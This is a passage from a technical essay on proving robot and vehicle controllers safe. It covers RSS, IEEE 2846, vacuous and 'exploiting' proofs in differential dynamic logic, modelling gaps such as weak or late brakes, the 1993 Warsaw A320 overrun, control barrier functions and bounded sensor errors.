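Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded while it owned Mobileye, raise a more serious concern about other events on the road. A boulder can stop the car in front faster than any brakes could. Another car can cut in too close, or the car ahead can swerve and reveal a much slower one. Choosing values that cover the worst conditions soon becomes absurd, since at 25 m/s a car on ice behind one with excellent grip needs to stay 727 m back.

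Their answer is to divide driving conditions into many small sets and prove safety separately within each. Whether the car has picked the right set is then a matter of probability. Traffic would stop if every car assumed that each parked vehicle hid a child about to run out, so a car might instead assume a low risk in the middle of the night and a very high one after a ball rolls into the street. This approach seems sensible because, although it still relies on an assumption about the child, somebody can estimate how often that assumption fails.

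RSS also depends on social judgements. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, notes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), RSS can also assign responsibility wrongly when a car departs from the prescribed response and other road users benefit. To avoid relying on a single standard, *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays a conflict with each of three driver models, one of which is RSS, in place of the other car. It keeps the offending car's path unchanged and checks whether the verdict depends on the model.

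### Who decides what is reasonable?

The engineering association IEEE addressed reasonable assumptions in IEEE 2846, its 2022 standard for automated road vehicles. In slides presenting the draft, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as *reasonably foreseeable* if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities that a safety model must bound. For a pedestrian crossing the road, for example, these include the pedestrian's speed and reaction time.

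The bounds are symbols with no assigned values. The slides mention only two numerical precedents in regulation. A German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and a United Nations rule classes a system's own braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. IEEE (2024) later published a recommended practice for choosing and validating values. IEEE warns that complying with it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

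The standard doesn't apply to indoor robots, but the slides include measured pedestrian speeds, which give an idea of how realistic V = 1 m/s is.

| V (m/s) | Whose speed | Clearance for passive safety (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Assumed in the example | 1.70 |
| 1.5 | Average at a crosswalk without signals | 2.25 |
| 1.93 | Average at another crosswalk | 2.73 |
| 4.0 | Fastest jogger in a laboratory | 5.00 |
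| 4.6 | Fastest jaywalker in one study | 5.66 |
| 12.4 | Fastest runner listed | 14.24 |

So 1 m/s is too low even for the average pedestrian in these studies, but it's harder to say what speed would be high enough. Someone has measured a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s, which makes that speed foreseeable on a literal reading of the definition. A robot that allowed for it would need 5.66 m of free floor to accelerate at walking pace. People in a hospital corridor presumably run less often than people dodging traffic, but someone has to measure that, because a proof can't establish it.

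### The robot that never moves

As V grows, the robot spends more time waiting for people to go away. A robot that never moves satisfies all four properties above, provided it starts clear of any obstacle, because they are *safety* properties in the logician's sense: they require that something bad never happens. A *liveness* property requires that something wanted eventually happens, and it must be proved separately.

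Mitsch and colleagues first consider a robot driving along a straight, empty lane to a target region. They prove that at least one run reaches the region and that no run overshoots it. The region must be long enough to stop in, which at an approach speed of 1 m/s means more than 0.55 m. As with the trolley, "at least one run" is a weak guarantee, because the controller could still brake forever. They wrote a second controller with fewer choices, which brakes only when it has to, and proved that it always reaches the region before a deadline. A robot that starts from rest 10 m short of the region needs a deadline of just over 12 s: one second to speed up, ten to cover the distance, one to brake, and one control period in reserve.

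Other traffic makes this harder, since an obstacle can always prevent progress by blocking the way. For a robot that has to cross another vehicle's path, Mitsch and colleagues assume a minimum speed for the other vehicle, whereas passive safety relied on a maximum. Again they first prove that a successful run exists, which here may depend on helpful choices by the other vehicle. A second theorem covers everything the other vehicle may do under this assumption and gives a deadline for the robot to pass. If the other vehicle is 4 m from the crossing and never slower than 0.5 m/s, it may take 8 s to get there. A robot waiting 2 m from the crossing then needs slightly more than 2 s to pass, so the deadline is a little over 10 s. If the other vehicle stops on the crossing, the assumption no longer holds and the robot may wait indefinitely.

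### Harm without a forbidden collision

All of these properties concern positions, speeds and what the robot can see, and none covers what it is carrying. A change that improves the robot by the proof's standard can therefore make it more dangerous to people nearby. Suppose an engineer wants smaller margins and raises the braking deceleration b from 1 to 5 m/s². The distance to a fixed wall falls from 0.60 m to 0.16 m, and the theorem still applies. But a box on the robot's flat top now slides forward during braking if its coefficient of friction is below about 0.5, and it may land on somebody's foot.

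The properties may also fail to rule out crushing. A robot that stops a centimetre from someone standing against a wall is passively safe, even if it has just blocked their only way out from between a closing door and the door frame.

The properties also do not distinguish degrees of contact. Brushing a sleeve at 0.05 m/s violates passive safety just as much as hitting someone at full speed. For a robot that lifts patients or hands tools to people, a positive distance is the wrong requirement because the job involves contact. A useful theorem would have to limit force or pressure, which requires a model of contact, and none of these proofs has one. The skull-base surgery proof keeps the tool inside the surgeon's planes but likewise does not limit how hard the tool presses on the tissue there.

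## Can a faulty controller be proved safe?

A bad controller can satisfy a safety theorem if the theorem's assumptions are badly written. KeYmaera X is still correct in this case, because the formula it proves is valid. The problem is that the formula doesn't cover runs that fail a test, because dL discards them.

### Deleting the crash

The crudest case takes two lines:

`?(d > 5 ∧ d < 3);`
`v := 100`

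No distance is both above 5 and below 3, so this program has no complete runs. Any property therefore holds after every run, including that the robot has stopped and that 1 = 2.

A contradiction can be hard to see, so programmers can write one by accident. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The example program relies on a search function that is specified to return a position strictly between two given positions. One call passes 0 and 1, which have no whole number between them. Dafny then proves that an entry of the list [42, 43] equals 45, and by default it gives no warning.

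A model can also be wrong without containing a contradiction. The corridor robot moves by d′ = −v. Suppose someone adds the condition d ≥ 0 to this equation because a robot can't be inside a wall. Every run must then end no later than when the robot reaches the wall, so *safe* holds even for a controller that always drives at full speed. Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023), in *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, call a safety proof vacuous if safety already follows from such constraints on the physics.

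### A wall that moves out of the way

Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, study two subtler errors, in which each assumption looks sensible by itself. Their example is a car that must stop for stationary obstacles. Its perception software reports where the obstacle is. A *nominal controller*, which the model treats as a black box, does the ordinary driving and requests an acceleration. A *safety controller* checks the request and overrides it with hard braking if necessary. Only the safety controller needs verifying, and the formula is

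`init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*] x ≤ o`

where x is the position of the car and o that of the obstacle. This is their first faulty model (Model 3), with s, A, b and T as before:

| Part | Program |
|---|---|
| *env* (perception) | `o := *; ?(o − x ≥ s²/2b)` |
| *aux* (nominal controller) | `a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)` |
| *ctrl* (safety controller) | `if not (o − x ≥ sT + AT²/2) then a := −B` |
| *plant* | `t := 0; x′ = s, s′ = a, t′ = 1 & s ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T` |

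B is the safety controller's braking, which is harder than b. The test in *env* excludes obstacles closer than the braking distance, which seems fair because no controller could stop for something that appears right in front of the bumper. The mistake is in *ctrl*, which checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle during the next period and leaves out the distance it needs to brake afterwards. For the robot at 1 m/s, the threshold is about 5 cm instead of 60 cm. KeYmaera X still proves the formula, with x ≤ o as the loop invariant.

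Suppose the robot is running this controller and moving at 1 m/s, 0.55 m from a wall. The wall passes the test in *env* because 0.55 m is more than the braking distance of 0.50 m. The nominal controller requests full acceleration, and the safety controller allows it. One period later the robot is moving at 1.05 m/s, the wall is 0.499 m away, and stopping takes 0.551 m. A crash is now unavoidable but hasn't happened yet, so x ≤ o still holds. In the next round *env* chooses a new position for the obstacle, and its test discards every position less than 0.551 m away, including the wall's current one. The run therefore continues only if the wall has jumped back by at least 5 cm.

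With a real wall, if the nominal controller keeps requesting full acceleration, the robot starts braking 7 cm from the wall and hits it at about 1.3 m/s.

Selvaraj and colleagues call such a controller *exploiting*. The test in *env* was supposed to remove situations that no controller could handle. Because it runs in every round, it also removes hopeless situations that the controller itself caused. A monitor that checks the assumption on the real robot doesn't help much, because it raises the alarm at 0.499 m, one decision too late. The same problem occurs in *reactive synthesis*, where a tool builds a controller from a specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, so does the guarantee". The controller may satisfy the specification by making an assumption false.

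Their remedy is an extra condition on the loop invariant J:

J(x, s, o) ∧ o ≤ o⁺ → ⟨env⟩(o = o⁺)

Whenever the invariant holds, *env* must be able to leave the obstacle where it was or put it farther away. In the general version, any relation R between old and new positions can replace o ≤ o⁺. By Theorem 1, if this condition holds and each round preserves J, then the other three parts preserve J for every position that R allows, including the old one, so the controller no longer depends on the obstacle moving in its favor.

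With x ≤ o as J, the condition fails. A robot moving at 1 m/s, 0.40 m from the wall, satisfies J, but *env* can't leave the wall where it is. The natural replacement for J is the assumption in *env*, o − x ≥ s²/2b, essentially the room-to-stop invariant from the wall example. The condition now holds, because any state that satisfies J also passes the test in *env*. But the controller doesn't preserve this J, as the robot at 0.55 m shows, so the proof correctly fails at the controller.

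### A safety controller with nothing to do

The second faulty model, Model 4, differs only in *aux*. Suppose the designers know that the nominal controller never requests an acceleration that would carry the car farther in one period than its present braking distance:

sT + aT²/2 ≤ s²/2b

This applies to requests that leave the car moving forwards, or just stopped, at the end of a full period. For stronger braking, a must be −b.

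The obstacle is now at least s²/2b away, and the car moves at most s²/2b before the next round, so the car can't pass the obstacle whether or not the safety controller steps in. The proof therefore succeeds with the same wrong threshold as before, and it would succeed without a safety controller.

The new requirement is also much stronger than it looks, because it keeps the car parked in every run of the model. At 1 m/s it permits full acceleration, since 5 cm is well under the braking distance of 50 cm. But the model starts the car at rest, where the braking distance is zero, so the car may not set off.

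To detect this error, one can delete *ctrl* and ask whether J survives:

J → [env; aux; plant] J

If this formula is valid, the proof has not verified the controller. The developer therefore wants to prove that, from some state satisfying the invariant J, *env*, *aux* and the plant can violate J without the controller. Selvaraj and colleagues expect a direct proof to be awkward for large models, so Theorem 2 splits the task in two. First, from some state that satisfies J, *env* and *aux* must be able to produce a request that violates J. Second, the plant, acting on that request, must be able to reach a state where J is still violated.

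A request can violate the invariant before the car has moved only if the invariant looks one period ahead. They therefore include the requested acceleration in it:

(s + aT)² ≤ 2b(o − x − sT − aT²/2)

This holds if the car will still have room to stop after a full period at acceleration a. For a = −b it reduces to the ordinary room-to-stop condition. The robot at 0.55 m meets the ordinary condition, but if it carried out a request for full acceleration, it would no longer have room to stop after one period. Only the safety controller can prevent this.

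### What the conditions accept

The corrected controller in Model 5 adds the missing braking distance, (s + AT)²/2b, to its threshold, which gives the robot the familiar 0.60 m. Selvaraj and colleagues tried the three models with and without the extra conditions:

| Model | Loop invariant | Extra condition | Proof succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, wall moves away | x ≤ o | none | yes |
| 3 | x ≤ o | wall can stay put | no |
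| 3 | room to stop | wall can stay put | no |
| 4, controller not needed | x ≤ o | none | yes |
| 4 | x ≤ o | controller needed | no |
| 5, correct | x ≤ o | none | yes |
| 5 | x ≤ o | both | no |
| 5 | room to stop | both | yes |

The ordinary proof succeeds for all three models. With the weak invariant, even the correct controller fails the extra conditions, so a failure may mean only that the developer needs a better invariant. In *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024) relate such an invariant to the *maximal control invariant set*, the largest set of states from which some controller can stay safe forever. They think the European train proof avoided these errors because Platzer and Quesel built its invariant from a condition on whether the train was still controllable.

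Both theorems leave some room for error. Someone has to choose R, and choosing o ≤ o⁺ excludes approaching obstacles. Theorem 2 guarantees only that the controller matters in at least one run, so the assumptions could still have removed most of the other difficult cases.

### Can the model run at all?

A simpler check is to use the angle brackets to prove that at least one run exists and ends safely. This exposes an outright contradiction, but Model 4 passes because staying parked counts as a safe run.

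Proving that some run achieves something is more informative. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), a study of open-source self-driving software, includes a liveness proof in KeYmaera X alongside the safety proof. If the speed is outside a target band, the proof first shows that accelerating or braking can bring it inside, then continues from a speed within the band. A car that can never start moving would fail such a check.

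Differential equations make these proofs harder. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) lists three ways a motion can fail to reach its goal. It can approach the goal forever without arriving, its equations can stop having a solution before it arrives, or it can be able to reach the goal only by leaving the region where the model allows it to move. The third would reveal a badly placed constraint in the plant.

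### Planting a bug

Another check is to make the controller wrong on purpose and confirm that the proof fails. For example, deleting the braking distance from the correct threshold in Model 5 produces the faulty controller of Model 3, yet the safety formula remains provable. A developer who tried this would have discovered the moving wall without either theorem.

Software engineers automate the idea as *mutation testing*. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) made small changes to 794 Dafny programs and looked for altered versions that still met their specifications. In one example, a program returns the elements that two lists have in common. With a block of code deleted, it always returns an empty list, but the proof still succeeds because the specification forbids wrong elements without requiring all the right ones. Some changes have no effect on a program's behaviour, so a passing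 version doesn't always indicate a weak specification. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 passing versions by hand and found five weak specifications.

Real bugs are a more convincing test than artificial ones. *SWE-Proof*, a 2026 benchmark for fixing software with machine-checked proofs, uses both. It checked 1,709 programs from before a known repair against the specifications that the repaired versions meet, and all of them failed, as they should. The verifiers also rejected all but 294 of 25,457 artificial changes.

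Repeating this for a robot is slow, because each altered model needs a new proof attempt, and the time for the arithmetic can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. A failed attempt is also inconclusive unless it produces a concrete example of a crash, since the prover may have needed more help. Dotzel and colleagues therefore designed a proof calculus that records which constraints a single proof uses. In their example, a skydiver may stay in free fall only above 100 m and only if the speed will remain below a limit for another T seconds, but the 100 m condition turns out to be unnecessary.

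The calculus had not yet been implemented, and the worked example also lists the speed test as removable. This must be a mistake, because without the test the modelled skydiver can fall 1,000 m with the parachute closed and land at about 140 m/s.

### Looking for empty proofs

Researchers have long studied *vacuity* in *model checking*, where a program automatically explores the possible states of a system. A standard example is a rule such as "every request gets an answer", which holds trivially in a system where no requests occur. A tool can search for parts of a property that could change without affecting the verdict. But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that some definitions of vacuity require algorithms that take a lot of computation, and that users don't regard every vacuity as a problem. A rule about cyclists, for example, is vacuous but harmless in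 a warehouse that has none.

Tomb and Joshi apply a related idea to programs by recording which statements a proof needed. A line of code that the proof never used is either unreachable or unconstrained by the specification. In four collections of Dafny code, the median extra time for this recording ranged from −4% to 6%. Sixty-nine of the warnings in one collection came from a contradiction in Dafny's background axioms, and the developers have since removed that contradiction. An older technique, which tries to prove "false" at many points in a program, produced 2,897 warnings on another of the collections, where the new method gave 78. The new method can still miss gaps, because the solver may report statements that the proof didn't need.

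All these checks compare parts of a model with one another, so they can't detect an assumption that is consistent but false. Suppose the correct model uses b = 1 m/s² for a robot whose worn brakes can deliver only 0.5 m/s². The model still passes every check: it has many runs, the wall can stay in place, the safety controller is needed, and adding the bug from Model 3 makes the room-to-stop proof fail. But the robot accelerates one last time at 0.60 m, as the theorem permits, and hits the wall at about 0.74 m/s.

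## What if the robot does not move as the equations say?

Worn brakes are only one way a real robot can depart from the equations in its proof. Mitsch and colleagues model the robot as a point that travels along circular arcs on a flat floor, changes speed at exactly the commanded rate, and stays put once its speed reaches zero. This is still more realistic than the dynamic window algorithm, which treats speed as constant between decisions. Differences between the real robot and the model are harmless as long as the real robot stops at least as soon as the modelled one, but several of them make it stop later.

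### What the equations leave out

| Simplification | What it leaves out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The body is a point or a disc | Corners and length | A cart measuring 0.8 by 0.4 m needs a disc 0.89 m across, which won't fit through an 0.85 m doorway |
| Wheels never slip | Skidding and sideways drift | On a wet floor, the robot leaves the arc it chose |
| Commands take effect at once | Lag in motors and brakes | At 1 m/s, a lag of 0.2 s adds 0.2 m |
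| Braking is constant | Gradual build-up, heat, wear | Brakes that build up evenly over 0.2 s act as if they came on about 0.1 s late |
| The ground is flat | Gravity on slopes | Going down a ramp of 1 in 12, gravity cancels 0.8 m/s² of braking |
| The load never changes | Extra mass | The same braking force on twice the mass gives half the deceleration |
| The body is rigid and upright | Flexing, swaying, tipping | A robot with its centre of mass 1 m up and 10 cm behind the front wheels starts to tip when it brakes at 0.98 m/s² |

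Treating the body as a disc mostly wastes space. The other simplifications can cause a collision, but an engineer can compensate for some of them by choosing the constants carefully, for example by setting b to the braking available on the steepest ramp with the heaviest load. Mitsch and colleagues suggest taking b from the minimum specification of the brakes, or from what the current terrain allows. No value of b describes skidding sideways or falling over, so this doesn't help with a robot that does either.

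### Why the equations are so simple

A dL proof breaks a hybrid program down into statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison. An algorithm can decide every such statement, though slowly. This is no longer true if the statements can also include the sine function. Since sin x is zero only at whole multiples of π, sine can be used to express statements about whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those.

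A robot that turns seems to need sine and cosine, because at heading θ it moves at s cos θ in one direction and s sin θ in the other. Mitsch and colleagues avoid them by storing the cosine and sine of the heading as two ordinary variables, dx and dy. When the robot turns at rate ω, these change according to

dx′ = −ω·dy,  dy′ = ω·dx

which contain only products. The catch is that the robot's path still has no formula that the arithmetic can handle. The proof therefore relies on facts that stay true during the motion: the pair (dx, dy) keeps length 1, the speed after t seconds is s + at, and the robot stays within a square around its starting point. The square's half-width is the distance driven. Somebody has to find facts like these, and they have to be strong enough to imply safety.

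Proofs quickly become more work as the machines become more realistic. A robot arm with six joints, modeled the same way, needs a sine, a cosine and a speed for each joint. That makes 18 variables before the model includes any obstacles, as many as in the ACAS X formulas that the general procedure could not handle. The equations are also more complicated, because a torque at one joint accelerates all the others by amounts that depend on the arm's posture. Mitsch and colleagues warn that proofs about such detailed models may need people to simplify the arithmetic first, for example by abbreviating long terms or hiding irrelevant facts from the solver.

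A detailed model also has more constants to measure, and an error in any of them can make the model wrong. For a slow robot on wheels, a crude model with a pessimistic b is often better.

### Weak brakes and late brakes

Suppose the robot is driving at 1 m/s and accelerates 0.6025 m from the wall, the closest distance at which the proof allows it to. After one period it is moving at 1.05 m/s with 0.551 m left, which is just enough to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s².

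A slippery floor that gives only 0.5 m/s² has the same effect as the worn brakes. The robot needs 1.10 m to stop, and its speed v at the wall follows from

v² = 1.05² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.551 = 0.551

which gives the same 0.74 m/s. Half the braking removes half the kinetic energy, which leaves 71% of the speed.

Suppose the floor is dry but the brakes engage 0.2 s late. The robot coasts 0.21 m, which leaves 0.341 m for braking, and it hits the wall at 0.65 m/s. If the motors keep accelerating it during the delay, it hits the wall at 0.96 m/s.

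T should have included this delay. With T = 0.25 s, the limit rises from 0.60 m to 1.06 m. A developer who knows that the control loop runs twenty times a second will naturally enter 0.05 s instead.

### A proof that allows for weak brakes

Weak brakes can go into the model explicitly. In another version of their robot, Mitsch and colleagues insert a step between the controller and the plant:

`δ := *; ?(0 < Δ ≤ δ ≤ 1); ã := δ·a`

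The controller commands the acceleration a, but the robot gets ã, which is smaller by a factor δ. The controller doesn't know δ and relies only on its lower limit, Δ. The factor can change with every decision, so the robot may accelerate on good floor and then have to brake on a slippery patch. Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety for this model with the condition

distance > s²/(2bΔ) + Vs/(bΔ) + (A/(bΔ) + 1)(AT²/2 + T(s + V))

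This condition is the same as the earlier one for moving obstacles, except that it replaces b with bΔ, the weakest braking the robot can get. The acceleration A keeps its full value.

If the robot is moving at 1 m/s, people walk at up to 1 m/s, and braking may fall to half strength, the required distance rises from 1.70 m to 3.30 m, because braking from 1.05 m/s takes 2.10 s instead of 1.05 s. Including the last period of acceleration before braking, the robot covers 1.15 m and a person walking towards it covers 2.15 m. For a fixed wall (V = 0), the required distance rises from 0.60 m to 1.15 m.

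The theorem covers fewer floor conditions than one might expect. The factor δ affects only how fast the robot gains or loses speed, so the modelled robot follows its arc exactly, even on ice. A parked robot in the model also stays parked on any ramp, because its acceleration is zero and multiplying zero by δ gives zero. Δ must be greater than zero, which rules out complete brake failure, and someone has to choose its value.

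A low Δ is safer but makes the robot less useful. In the doorway with 0.25 m of clearance, the robot could drive at 0.12 m/s among moving obstacles. With Δ = 0.5 it can drive at only about 0.04 m/s, so it takes more than 20 s to advance one metre. It is this slow on dry floors too, although the floor may be wet only once a month. Mitsch and colleagues allow the bounds to change with current conditions, so a robot could use a higher Δ whenever the floor is known to be dry. The proof then depends on that knowledge being correct, which a plant monitor might check while the robot drives.

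### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives a second-by-second account of the accident and shows how braking logic can work as designed and still fail to stop a vehicle.

An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Fully deployed spoilers or reversers are dangerous in flight, so the A320 locked them until it was on the ground, which its computers inferred from the landing gear. They released the spoilers if both main legs carried enough weight to compress their shock absorbers, at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both sides turned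 faster than 72 knots. The reversers required weight on both legs. The pilots could not override either lock. The wheel brakes had a separate condition on wheel speed.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in wind, and added 20 knots to their approach speed. They also had a strong tailwind, and banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right main gear touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left gear did not register the ground until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The spoilers and reversers then began to deploy, and the wheel brakes started working about four seconds after that. The commission concluded that the tyres had probably been aquaplaning from early in the landing roll. Tyres riding on a film of water grip poorly and are slow to spin up. The aircraft left the runway at 72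 knots and hit an embankment 90 m further on. A pilot and a passenger died.

The lock was there to ensure a safety property, that the spoilers and reversers never deploy fully in the air, and it worked. The liveness property, that they deploy soon after landing, depended on the assumption that an aircraft on the ground presses firmly on both landing gear legs or spins the wheels on both sides. That assumption, which belonged to E in Jackson's terms, was false for nine seconds.

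In those nine seconds the aircraft covered 755 m. The commission calculated that, at the average deceleration it later achieved, the aircraft would have needed about 310 m more runway to stop. At the same deceleration, full braking from the first touchdown would have stopped it roughly 200 m before the end of the runway.

The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, since the crew could have broken off the landing and tried again. It listed the braking design and the manual's missing information about landing distances as contributing factors. It also recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. An override might have saved this aircraft, but it would also let a pilot deploy the spoilers or reversers by mistake in the air.

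### Control barrier functions

Much recent work on robot safety uses a relative of the loop invariant called a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. For the robot and its wall, the room-to-stop invariant supplies one:

h = distance − s²/2b

A *safety filter* sits between the ordinary controller and the motors. At each step it looks for the command closest to the requested one that satisfies

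h′ + α(h) ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate at which h changes. In the definition that Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, use, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may therefore use up its margin quickly while the margin is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it is gone. If h starts at zero or above, it stays there.

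The filter has to calculate h′ from a model of the robot's motion. In the example, the model gives h′ = −s(1 + a/b), so full braking (a = −b) makes h′ zero and preserves the remaining margin. If the floor allows only half the assumed braking, the true value is −s/2. At 1 m/s, the robot starts losing half a metre of margin per second, although the filter calculates no loss. If this happens at the edge of the safe set, the robot leaves the set immediately.

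An unmodelled delay has a similar effect. Kiss and colleagues explain that a filter designed without accounting for the delay checks the condition for the robot's present state, although the command will act on a later one. They instead predict that later state from the present one and the commands already on their way to the motors, and check the condition there. The prediction requires accurate knowledge of the delay and the dynamics, so they add a margin for prediction errors up to an assumed size. They demonstrated this in a simulation of adaptive cruise control.

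Researchers had encountered both problems with trucks. *Input-to-State Safety with Input Delay in Longitudinal Vehicle Control* (Molnar, Alan and colleagues, 2022) treated a truck's slow response as a delay and showed in simulation that a filter that accounted for the delay had advantages over designs that ignored it. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) recorded the difference between commanded and actual acceleration on a full-size truck, then tested a more cautious filter on the same truck.

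A filter that interferes as little as possible lets the robot reach the edge of the safe region, so small errors matter. In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), simulated drones cleared obstacles by between 0 and 1 mm. At 1 m/s, a delay of one millisecond is enough to use up that margin. Some guarantees also cover only the instants at which the controller acts. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves that h is non-negative at every step, whereas a dL proof also covers the motion between steps.

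### Barrier functions on real machines

In *LBA-CBF*, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the dynamics change without warning. They flew a Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, past an obstacle while a fan blew it sideways. With a filter whose fixed model ignored the wind, the drone crossed the safety limit in six of eight flights. In a separate hovering test, the drone crashed into the obstacle after about 8 s.

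Their own filter keeps a bank of 250,000 candidate wind forces. At every step it checks how well each would have predicted the last three movements, and uses the best. The drone stayed within the limit in all eight flights. The filter also kept the drone safe while it carried a swinging weight on a rope, which the team then cut in mid-air. The guarantee holds only if the filter is using at least one candidate as pessimistic as the truth and some command satisfies the filter.

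A simulation with gusty wind and an unknown load compared several approaches from 26 starting points:

| Filter | Safe runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true wind and load | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |
| Three other adaptive filters | 62–88% | 92–100% |
| Worst-case margin | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |

The worst-case filter was safe only because the drone climbed out of the test area within 0.35 s and never came back, which is safe in the same trivial sense as a robot that never moves. The comparison somewhat favours LBA-CBF, since its candidates included different loads, while the other adaptive filters could represent only extra forces. When those other filters were used, every collision came after a moment when no permitted command satisfied the conditions. The program then passed on the original request, which ignored obstacles.

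A conservative model doesn't always prevent crashes, either. AL-Sunni and colleagues also drove a small race car with a fixed model that they describe as too conservative. The car strayed from its planned path and crashed, both with plastic tyres and with rubber ones.

A physical buffer can absorb small errors. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), noise and model mismatch occasionally pushed a ground robot's barrier value below zero, but a small buffer zone prevented collisions. A filter can also help when its model is wrong. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reduced the friction from 1.0 to 0.70 without updating any of the models. At 4 m/s, the planner was unsafe on 7 of 16 courses alone and on one with the filter, so the filter reduced failures but did not guarantee safety.

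### Legs, arms and contact

One set of equations can describe most of a cart's driving because its wheels normally stay on the ground, but a walking robot's equations change whenever a foot lands, lifts or starts to slide. A four-legged robot has 81 possible combinations, since each foot can be in the air, planted or sliding. A landing foot also changes the robot's speed almost instantly. Hybrid programs can express this jump, but someone has to specify how much speed remains after the impact, which differs between carpet and concrete.

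Robot arms have a similar problem when they touch things. Suppose an arm wipes a table, and the contact behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. A 2 mm error in the arm's position then changes the force by 20 N, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. A model accurate to 2 mm may therefore be too inaccurate for limiting how hard the arm presses, even though it works well for keeping the arm away from the table.

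Avoiding contact is easier. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) simulated a humanoid whose controller had an inaccurate model of the robot. Despite this error, the paper's filter kept the robot's hands from hitting its torso as they followed circles that would have led to a collision without the filter.

For walking robots, engineers usually plan with a simple model and treat everything the legs do differently as a disturbance of limited size. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) did this with a four-legged robot, and ran hardware trials in which the robot crossed loose, slippery ground while people tried to push or stop it. The guarantee holds only if unmodelled motion, errors in estimating the robot's state, and the gap between planned and actual movement all stay within the assumed limits.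 Someone has to measure those limits, because the simple model can't supply them. *SafeMind* (2026), also about four-legged robots, calls its safety condition a target rather than an unconditional guarantee, because impacts and gaps in perception can disturb the model.

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, tested such a simple model on a Unitree Go2, a robot dog. They sent it at 1 m/s along a course 3 m long and 1 m wide, over a wooden ramp that slanted sideways and had slippery plates on it. Their model leaves out the legs and treats the robot as moving exactly as commanded, apart from a random disturbance. With an ordinary barrier filter, which took the disturbance to be zero, the robot consistently slid out of the safe area, as it did with no filter.

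The team then recorded 5,000 steps of movement on the course and built a filter that leaves room for similar disturbances. With it, the robot succeeded in four of five runs. All five were on the ramp that supplied the data, so they don't show how well the filter would work on a different one. The mathematical guarantee also weakens over time. In their simulations, Mestres and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of failure at each step, which guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, or two seconds. Far more than 12% of the simulated runs stayed safe.

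Both the drone and the robot dog got their positions from a motion-capture system, which few robots have outside a laboratory. Their filters failed because of how the robots moved, even though the positions were accurate.

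## What does the proof assume about sensing and perception?

Outside a laboratory, a robot has to work out where things are from cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A *perception module*, usually a neural network, turns the sensor data into positions, speeds and labels such as "pedestrian". The proof about the wall contains no such module. Its controller reads the distance from the same variable that the equations of motion use, so the reading is correct by definition.

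### Errors with a known limit

In two further versions of their robot, Mitsch and colleagues separate the measurement from the truth. In the first, a new step before each decision chooses a measured position p̂:

`p̂ := (*, *); ?(‖p̂ − p‖ ≤ Δp)`

The robot's true position is p, and the measured position p̂ can be anywhere within Δp of it. The controller uses p̂ to make decisions, but the robot moves from p. Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety for this model after adding Δp to the required distance. For a robot driving at 1 m/s among people who walk at up to 1 m/s, a position error of up to 0.1 m raises the required distance from 1.70 m to 1.80 m.

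The second version does the same for speed. The measured speed ŝ is within Δs of the true one, so the controller calculates with ŝ + Δs, the highest speed the robot could have. If the reading is 1 m/s and may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the margin becomes

1.1²/2 + 1.1 + 2 × (0.00125 + 0.05 × 2.1) = 1.92 m

The speed error adds about twice as much to the distance the robot must keep from people as the position error does, because a faster robot needs more room to brake and people can walk farther towards it while it brakes. Allowing for either error doesn't make the proof much harder. The proof takes 57,775 steps with the position error and 54,601 with the speed error, compared with 51,956 with perfect sensing.

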